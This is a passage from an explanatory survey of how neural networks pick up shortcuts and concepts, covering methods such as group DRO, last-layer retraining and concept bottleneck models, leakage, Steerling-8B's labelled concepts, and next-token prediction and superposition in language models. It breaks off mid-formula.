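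Group DRO doesn't help much if the network can fit every training picture, because the loss then approaches zero in every group. On the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% both with and without group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping early or strongly penalizing large weights. With the strong penalty, plain training did poorly on the rare groups of Waterbirds, with 21.3% accuracy in the worst group, while group DRO reached 84.6%.

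They improved this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, since a network memorizes small groups more easily. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. The table shows worst-group accuracy after they tuned all three methods. In MultiNLI, the third data set, a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it can use words like "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts".

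| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling did slightly worse than plain training on MultiNLI, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rarest group. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%. Some loss of average accuracy is hard to avoid, because the background predicts the label in data like the training data.

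Both methods need a group label for every training picture, so someone has to know the shortcut and annotate it. Imprecise annotations can still help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for a person's sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups.

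### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may not represent the bird at all, or may represent it but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the background with plain grey. They compared networks trained on versions of Waterbirds in which different shares of the birds had a matching background.

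| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception could recognize the birds without the background. The researchers also found that a network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A land background can therefore outweigh a waterbird that the network would recognize against plain grey, and giving the background less weight would correct the error.

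Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore changes only the last layer:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every group is equally large.

This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Training a whole network on a subset with equal-sized groups, which can contain at most 56 pictures from each group, gives a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%.

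Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the small set, but someone still has to know what the shortcut is. Waterbirds also makes the method easier to apply than most real data would. The researchers retrained on the validation set, which is about a quarter the size of the training set but has half of each kind of bird on the "wrong" background. It therefore has about 600 such pictures, compared with 240 in the training set. Group DRO uses the validation set only to choose its settings.

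The features for recognizing birds may also come from ImageNet, whose classes include many bird species. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on pairs of pictures, such as a digit above a piece of clothing, with the clothing as the core feature and the digit as the shortcut. When the two always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the clothing from their activations. This worked much less well when the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck, unless the training data included some pairs that didn't match. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a hard feature can become difficult to read out of a network if the task never requires it.

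A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers represent. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted photographs raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0% on pictures such as the cat with elephant skin. Training the whole network on those photographs raised it far more.

The results are less consistent for language. Kirichenko and colleagues improved the worst-group accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. In a similar test in *UNMASK* (2026), retraining BERT's last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, and made almost no difference for RoBERTa, a related model. The hardest group in that test had only 87 examples, and BERT's result varied considerably between runs, but the 24-point drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

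If a network already represents the core feature, it may not need any retraining. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied networks that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and use the chest tube as a shortcut. In their training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a tube. If π_g is the share of patients in group g who have the disease, this formula converts a predicted probability r to what it would be if the share were π* in every group:

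r′ = (π*/π_g) · r / [(π*/π_g) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) · (1 − r)]

Suppose 75% of patients with a tube and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and π* is 50%. If a patient with a tube has a predicted probability of 0.6 and a patient without one has 0.4, the first probability drops to 0.33 and the second rises to 0.67, which reverses their order.

The researchers fitted correction curves with the same purpose to a validation set. They then measured how well the model separated patients who had a collapsed lung but no tube from patients who had a tube but no collapsed lung. The correction raised the AUC for these misleading cases from 0.23, far worse than guessing, to 0.73, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 for cases in which the presence or absence of a tube matched the diagnosis. On a measure combining both AUCs, the correction did better than retraining the last layer (0.73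 against 0.56).

The correction takes little computation, but the hospital has to know whether each new patient has a tube. It also leaves the ranking of patients within each group essentially unchanged, so it can't make a network better at telling apart two patients with tubes. The test set had only 100 X-rays.

### Modelling the picture given the label

The methods above still let the network stop learning once it can predict the label. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the picture given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule to choose a class:

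ŷ = the y with the largest p(x | y) · p(y)

To do this well, a network has to model the bird as well as the background. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are the basis of many image generators. To classify a photograph, their program adds random noise to it and has the network estimate that noise, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". It repeats this for 100 samples of noise and chooses the label with the lower average error:

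error(y) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise, x_t is the noisy picture, and ε_θ(x_t, y) is the network's estimate of the noise given the label y.

On Waterbirds, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for plain training, and an average accuracy of 96.8%, compared with 88.8%. The method used no group labels, even for choosing settings. The researchers trained all the classifiers from scratch, so these figures aren't comparable with those for networks pretrained on ImageNet. However, the generative classifier had one pretrained part, which compressed the pictures. When the researchers replaced it with a simple compression computed from the Waterbirds pictures, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%, still almost twice that of plain training.

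Their measurements are consistent with gradient starvation. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, the training signal from the majority group soon faded in an ordinary classifier but stayed strong in the generative one. Learning to predict the text doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Adding that task to an ordinary classifier left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

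A simple version shows when the method should work. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative classifier, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. If the features vary independently within each class, the weight on feature k is

w_k = (difference between the class means) / (variance within a class)

Li and colleagues used a core feature with class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Its weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance, 2/0.0225, or about 89. A shortcut that is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time has class means of +0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is only 4.4. Raising the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6 lowers its weight to 5.6, close to the shortcut's. In their experiments, the generative classifier made almost no use of the shortcut when the standard deviation was 0.15, but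 did worse than an ordinary classifier when it was 0.6.

A generative classifier therefore favours features that vary little within a class. This helps if the core feature varies less than the shortcut. For example, a bird's body may vary less than its surroundings. If the shortcut varies less, the classifier will rely on it instead.

The generative classifiers had the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five data sets, but their advantage over the best alternative was sometimes small (69.4% against 68.9% on CelebA). On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Generative classifiers are also slow, taking 200 passes through the network for each Waterbirds picture, and Li and colleagues say that using them currently requires too much computation to be practical.

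### Switching off shortcut units

If a network represents the bird and the background separately, it should be possible to remove the background and keep the bird. Individual units often respond to both, however. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from April 2026, first separated them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild the first network's activations from a larger set of units, few of which are active at a time. Its loss is

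‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |h_j|

where x is the original activation vector, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and h_j is the activation of unit j. The second term penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few units for each picture.

The researchers then measured how closely each unit's activation correlated with the shortcut in a small annotated set. They set the most strongly correlated 1% of the units to zero, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the original last layer. The annotated set has to be balanced or contain only one kind of bird. Otherwise, a unit that detects waterbirds would also correlate with water, and the method would remove it.

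With 25 annotated pictures per group, this method raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 67.9% to 83.3%, while last-layer retraining reached 78.4%. With annotations for waterbirds alone, it still reached 81.8%. On AlexNet, it reached only 41.2%, while last-layer retraining reached 58.4%.

A likely reason is that some networks mix the two kinds of feature more than others. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks only partly separate shortcut features, and that the degree of separation depends on the architecture. Ahsan and colleagues also report that accuracy hardly changed until they switched off more than 70% of the units. They take this as a sign of stable separation, but it might also mean that the classifier doesn't need most of the units.

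### Guidance from language models

None of these methods adds information about what a waterbird is. Text does contain such information, and Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of using it in a study from October 2026. Explicit guidance has a language model turn a description of each class into a list of numbers. It then trains the image network to make pictures as similar to one another as the descriptions of their classes are:

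loss = classification loss + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

For a batch of pictures, S_v contains the similarity between each pair of pictures as the image network represents them, and S_l contains the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. Implicit guidance places a frozen piece of a language model between the image network and its last layer, and adds no term to the loss. Neither method requires anyone to know what the shortcut is.

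Explicit and implicit guidance both helped only a little on Waterbirds. Accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and to 20.2% with implicit guidance.

The formula for explicit guidance suggests why. With two classes, S_l contains only two values, one for pairs of pictures from the same class and one for pairs from different classes. A network can match these values almost as well by grouping pictures by background as by grouping them by bird. With more classes, the descriptions convey how the classes are related, which ordinary labels leave out. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, explicit guidance raised ordinary test accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6%. Language guidance therefore seems better at supplying missing relations between classes than at making a network use the bird instead of the background.

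### Unknown shortcuts and real data

Several methods try to find the exceptions without annotations. Just Train Twice trains one network, treats its mistakes as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, using group labels only to choose its settings. When Li and colleagues chose the settings without group labels, it reached 32.9%, almost the same as plain training. They also trained from scratch, which may explain part of the difference, but the method still seems to need group labels to choose good settings.

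Examples that are hard to learn aren't always exceptions to a shortcut. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested methods for choosing smaller training sets from ten data sets. Some methods that favoured difficult examples produced sets with weaker shortcuts, but training on these sets didn't reliably make the networks more robust.

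A language model could also suggest possible shortcuts. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested such methods on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts for the type of car. All did worse than a simple classifier with no correction.

Removing one of several shortcuts can make a network rely more on the others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut alongside the background. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with plain training. Correcting for the background alone raised it to 93.4%, but made the network more likely to be misled by the watermark. Correcting for both raised it to 98.2%. The method edits images to vary the shortcuts and checks that the edits leave the bird unchanged. Without that check, worst-group accuracy fell to 85.6%.

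On less artificial data, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned plain training often matched, and sometimes beat, methods designed to reduce differences between groups. No method was best on every data set. Randomly altering the training pictures, which doesn't target any particular shortcut, improved both fairness and accuracy on several data sets.

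Training methods can greatly improve accuracy on the worst-performing group when someone has annotated the groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, from 41.7% to 74.5%. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.9%, so whether this is an improvement depends on how often the rare cases occur in practice and how much harm the errors do.

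*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five methods under harder conditions, with little data, very strong shortcuts, and the same shortcuts in the validation set. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates slightly altered pictures that change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. It was also the only one that didn't need group labels. An automated tool for finding the groups struggled with complex features and very rare exceptions.

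The shortage of exceptions also made it hard to choose between methods or settings. If a validation set contains only five waterbirds on land, one more correct answer raises that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is more than the difference between most methods on Waterbirds.

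## Does it help to label the intermediate concepts too?

Besides the class of a bird in a photograph, annotators can label the parts a birdwatcher would recognize it by, such as its wings, beak or belly. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of concepts that people have named, and then computes the class from those predictions alone. Ordinary networks overtook early versions of this idea in accuracy, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with modern image networks. If the model works as intended, its representation matches human concepts by design, because each concept has its own unit.

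### Two steps instead of one

Call the first half of the model g. It turns a picture x into one score per concept. The second half, f, turns those scores into a class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concept labels and teaches f to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two halves meet only after training.
- Sequential training starts with g and then trains f on g's predictions.
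- Joint training adjusts both halves at once to minimize a combined loss.

The combined loss for one picture is

loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y is the loss on the class y, L_C is the loss on concept j with label c_j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

The researchers tested the models on CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For the last column of the table, they trained new models on birds pasted onto other backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and the researchers shuffled the backgrounds among species for the test.

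| Training | Species correct | Concepts correct | Species correct, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 51.8% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 50.4% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% (with probes) | 37.3% |

The bottleneck lowered ordinary accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten signs that radiologists look for, all three bottleneck models made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

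When the backgrounds changed, the bottleneck models did much better than models trained on species labels alone. In training, each species appeared on only one kind of background, but black wings appeared on many because many species have them. The background was therefore a less reliable clue to black wings than to species. The bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every list of concepts to help.

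### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is really an artefact, she can overwrite that concept's value and have the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with a program that supplied the true values, so they didn't test how well people make such corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections also raised accuracy on the birds substantially, but only when they covered several groups of related concepts. The independent model benefited most, since its second half had learned from true values. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species are assumed to look alike.

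Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse in one case, a joint model trained on the knee data with a λ of only 0.01. The second half of that model had learned to use information in the concept scores other than the concepts themselves.

### Leakage

Researchers call this leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have yellow bellies, and "yellow belly" is the only concept. The true concept can't distinguish them, so the lowest possible class loss using it is log 2, or about 0.69. But suppose the network gives the concept a score of 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The second half of the network can still classify every bird correctly by splitting the scores at 0.8, which reduces the class loss almost to zero.

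The average concept loss is now 0.23. With a λ of 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0023 to the total loss. Leakage can still occur with a larger λ, because scores of 0.999 and 0.99 would separate the species just as well, with an average concept loss of about 0.006.

Because of the leak, a correction can also do harm. If a person confirms that the belly is yellow by setting the score to 1, the model assigns every bird to the first species. The scores form two clusters even though the concept has only one value, which is an example of what *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes as additional structure in the learned concept scores.

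Training the first half separately no longer rewards it for leaking extra information through the concept scores, but the scores can still leak it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect fours and fives in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. The right answer was always "no", so the concepts carried no information. Yet a second network, given only the two scores, could tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A concept's score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and different digits lie at different distances.

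In another experiment, the class was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the researchers labelled only two. When exactly one of those two is present, the class depends on the third, so a classifier given only the true values of the labelled concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained model with two units reached 0.999, and each unit also predicted the unlabelled concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

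Mahinpei and colleagues also gave the model a spare unit for the missing concept, but the unit didn't reliably learn it. They tried removing the correlations between the concept representations too, but each one still carried information about the others. Rounding every score to yes or no would stop the leak in the yellow-belly example, but with enough concepts, even the answers to meaningless yes-or-no questions can reveal a lot about a picture. The researchers think leakage can also be useful, because if a model does much better with scores than with rounded concepts, the list of concepts may need changing.

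### Beaks that aren't there

A concept label is itself a class label, so a network can learn it through a shortcut. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a bird photograph. A concept model trained on CUB still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape, and it predicted two of these even when the whole head was missing.

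The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same 112 labels. A model can therefore easily predict the label for a bird's bill from anything in the image that reveals its species.

Heidemann and colleagues studied the problem in computer-generated pictures of six solid shapes, where they could control which shapes appeared together. When a torus (a ring) always appeared with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), the network learned to recognize the torus and used it as a sign of the icosphere. On test pictures in which the two occurred independently, the network was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time. This failure would not have shown up on a test set with the same correlation as the training data.

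The damage can spread to other concepts. When cubes always appeared with toruses, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%, though cylinders weren't part of the pair. Training a separate network for each shape raised cylinder accuracy by 21 percentage points, but doing the same for the bird data would require 112 networks.

The researchers also gave more weight to training pictures that contained only one of the two correlated shapes. This raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. If each shape appears in half of the pictures, the share that contains only one of the two is (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation. That share is 6% at 0.88 and 3% at 0.94. At a correlation of 1 there are no such pictures, so the method can't be applied. The researchers tested it only on generated pictures with a single correlated pair, while real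 data have many.

### Right answers from the wrong digits

Concept labels are expensive, so some researchers leave them out and hope that the class labels will determine the concepts. Whether they do depends on the task. Suppose a model sees pictures of two handwritten digits, and the label is their sum. The model uses one network to read both pictures, then adds the readings. Two sevens have the label 14, and the network should read them the same way, so it has to read each as a 7. The same is true of every other digit, so the sums are enough to teach the network all ten.

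Now suppose the label says only whether the sum is odd. The network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. Given a 3 and an 8, it reads 1 and 0, adds them, and correctly answers "odd". It gets every label right even though it misreads eight of the ten digits. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies this kind of failure, known as a reasoning shortcut, which can happen without a misleading background. There are 2 · 5^10, or about 19.5 million, ways to read the ten digits that get every label right, because the network can read each digit as any digit of the same parity, or read each even digit as any odd one and each odd digit as any even one.

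A concept bottleneck model also has to learn the rule that combines the concepts, which allows more mistakes. Suppose the training set contains every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for a 2 followed by a 3 it gives −1, which isn't a possible answer.

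Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the right concepts and the right rule, apart from the order and names of the concepts, under four conditions:

1. The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
2. The true concepts determine the class.
3. When the model is undecided between two concept values that lead to different classes, its second half is less confident than it would be if the model were sure of one of them.
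4. No wrong combination of concepts and rule fits all the training labels.

To state the fourth condition formally, let α be the model's reading of the true concepts g, β its rule, and β* the true rule. A combination fits the labels if

β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data

and the intended solution has to be the only one, up to reordering and renaming. Labels on full sums meet this condition even if the model has to learn the rule. A 3 and a 5 give different sums when paired with the same digit, so the network can't treat them as the same. Labels on odd and even sums don't meet it.

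The experiments agree with the theory. The table shows a bottleneck model's F1 scores without concept labels. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | F1 for the class | F1 for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Class of a generated scene | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Driving action, real images | 0.62 | 0.43 |

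Several fixes that need no extra labels, such as making the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not improve the concepts on the odd-or-even task, although contrastive training did stop the network from merging different digits.

Concept labels helped, but not enough by themselves. On the task with the missing pairs, the class score for pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one was 0.01 without concept labels and 0.40 with all of them. It rose to 0.97 when the researchers also trained the second half directly on true concepts and their classes, as Koh and colleagues do in independent training. This requires no extra annotation once the concept labels exist.

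### Who writes the labels?

Labelling 112 attributes in 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million judgments, while labelling the species takes 11,788. The majority vote then reduces the attribute labels to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, or 22,400 entries. An expert could write this table directly with much less work, but it would not record what is visible in each photograph.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe newer methods in which large language models supply the concept labels. This saves human work, but Bortolotti and colleagues warn that wrong labels can pass on the language model's biases and lead to reasoning shortcuts. Sinha and Zhang also compare ten model designs, including the original. They credit four with preventing leakage, but none has all six of the properties they looked for.

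### Labelled concepts inside a language model

The company Guide Labs has made the largest attempt to build labelled concepts into a language model. It released the eight-billion-parameter *Steerling-8B* in February 2026 and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. A language model tagged millions of documents, and the company merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "infant feeding nutrition". A smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts, far more than people could have labelled.

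Guide Labs ran its own tests of the quality of these labels. Annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept, and judged that they formed a recognizable concept in 55% of ratings and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, they gave the machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The evidence is weaker for the labelling of individual passages. Another language model rated how well the predicted concepts fitted passages the labelling network hadn't seen, and its average rating was 2.94 out of 5.

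Steerling splits the internal state h, from which it predicts each word, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts without labels, and ε is the remainder. The unlabelled part follows a 2024 design by Ismail and colleagues for models that generate data. A word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so we can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to the score.

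The labels apply to whole passages, although the model computes concepts for each token (a word or part of a word). If k_t is a concept's activation at token t, the training program calculates the concept's probability for the passage as

1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

A single token with an activation of 0.95 gives 95%, which is what we want for a passage that mentions dessert once. But an activation of 0.02 on each of 150 tokens also gives about 95%, so the model can match the label without finding the words that express the concept.

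According to Guide Labs, the model detects labelled concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962, and its benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company also reports that more than 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions comes from concepts. That figure includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the predictions depend on the labelled ones alone.

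The remainder ε is whatever is left of h after subtracting the other two parts, so adding all three restores h completely. This makes it too strong to call the design a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", as Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* does. In Koh and colleagues' models, by contrast, the class depends only on the concept scores. Guide Labs says that removing the remainder has only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests the model makes little use of it there. However, that test leaves the unlabelled concepts in place.

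In a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its output. The formula partly rules this out, because every active concept changes the word scores unless other parts cancel it out. Leakage is harder to rule out. The technical report gives the example of a unit named "sports" that also carries information about gender. To limit this, Guide Labs replaces some of the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. An outside researcher could check for leakage using Mahinpei and colleagues' approach, by testing whether the "sports" unit predicts gender in texts where sports and gender are unrelated.

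Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that most labelled concepts in the model scored around 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, while most unlabelled ones scored around 0.20 to 0.30. The two distributions overlapped considerably, so many unlabelled concepts were about as coherent as the labelled ones.

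## How do language models acquire concepts without class labels?

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. Training uses the same softmax and cross-entropy loss as image classification, applied to the token that came next. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes the context as the feature and the next token as the label.

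When a language model learns "without labels", the labels come from the text itself instead of an annotator, as Rothschild notes. At each position, the label is the next token. An annotator who marks a 500-token review as sarcastic or sincere adds at most one bit of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each next token can carry up to about 17 bits, although most carry far less because much of any text is predictable.

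### One sentence, many targets

A sarcasm classifier would be trained on the post "Great, another delay. I just love waiting" with the label "sarcastic". A language model has no output for sarcasm. If each word is one token, it is trained to predict "delay" after "Great, another" and "waiting" after "I just love".

Recognizing the sarcasm helps with the second prediction. Few people sincerely write that they love waiting, so a model that reads the post literally might give "waiting" a probability of 1%. A model whose activations differ between sarcastic and sincere posts might give it 10%. The loss on this token is 4.6 for the first model and 2.3 for the second, so training favours features that track sarcasm. The same features help predict tokens in other posts, such as a complaint after "thanks a lot" or an annoyed reply.

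The training step works as it does for pictures of cows. When the model gives "waiting" a probability of 10%, the score for "waiting" gets an upward push of 0.9, and all the other tokens share a downward push of 0.9. The upward push strengthens every active feature that can raise the score. The word "delay" is one of them, because people who mention delays often mention waiting. A model can therefore predict this post fairly well from "delay" alone, without learning anything about sarcasm.

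Whether a language model learns the concept of sarcasm depends on its training text. The text must include enough posts in which sarcasm changes the next words and no easier-to-learn feature predicts the change. If a fraudulent invoice reads exactly like an honest one, representing fraud doesn't help a model predict the invoice's words, but it might help the model predict the words of a court report about the invoice.

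### From next words to concepts

The same context can occur several times with different continuations. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) combines them into one target, a list of probabilities:

p̂(token | context) = (times the token follows the context) / (times the context occurs)

If "this sticker can be" occurs ten times in the training text, followed five times by "placed", three times by "put" and twice by "attached", the loss is lowest when the model gives these words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. But most long contexts occur only once, so to predict new text, a model has to give similar contexts similar representations.

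*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces concepts back to a table of which words ever follow which contexts. Here is a tiny invented one, with a 1 where the word can follow:

| | "the" | "a" | "they" | "we" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| barn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| listen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the average, 0.5, from every entry leaves each one at either +0.5 or −0.5. A single pattern then accounts for the whole table, with "cow" and "barn" on one side and "arrive" and "listen" on the other. This pattern separates nouns from verbs, although nobody labelled the words as either. The paper shows that the linguistic concepts a large network learns emerge as the principal components, or strongest independent patterns, of such a table.

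Concepts learned from word use can still differ from people's own. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) object in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* that next-token training treats synonyms as competitors. If the text has "placed" after "this sticker can be", the training step lowers the scores of "put" and "attached", though either would fit. Training on other texts raises those scores again, so a model can still learn that the words are interchangeable, but only indirectly. *Conceptizer* (2026) similarly argues that no token vocabulary connects "safety", "protection" and "security".

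Zhang and colleagues changed the target from one token to a set T* of words that fit the context equally well:

loss = −log Σ p(t), summed over the tokens t in T*

If a model gives "placed" 30%, "put" 20% and "attached" 10%, the ordinary loss for "placed" is 1.20, but the loss for the whole set, with its combined 60%, is 0.51. The researchers took the sets from each model's top 100 predictions and trained nine open models a little further, on about two million tokens. The models' sentence representations then matched human similarity judgments better than after the same amount of ordinary training. Training on random sets of the same size worked less well than training on real synonyms. Scores also rose on multiple-choice tests of science and factual knowledge, but not on tests of common sense. Since the synonyms came from the models themselves, the models must already have grouped many of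 these words together.

### More features than dimensions

The lack of an output for sarcasm would matter little if a single unit inside the model represented sarcasm. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units responding to only one feature seem to be rare in large language models. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

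A unit can respond to more than one feature for a harmless reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units. Each unit responds to both features, but a simple rotation separates them perfectly. Features are harder to separate in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap.

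Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present. A later layer reads out a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

| Features present | Activations of the two units | Read-out of features 1, 2 and 3 |
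|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The first unit reacts to all three features, so no single name fits it. The read-out is exact when one feature is present and half as strong when two are. When all three are present, the activations are the same as when none are, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

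This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each of three features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 2.8% of inputs. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in half of the inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and found that the networks stored more of them when the features were rarer. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers consider it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

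Larger layers leave more room. For d directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap between two of them is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

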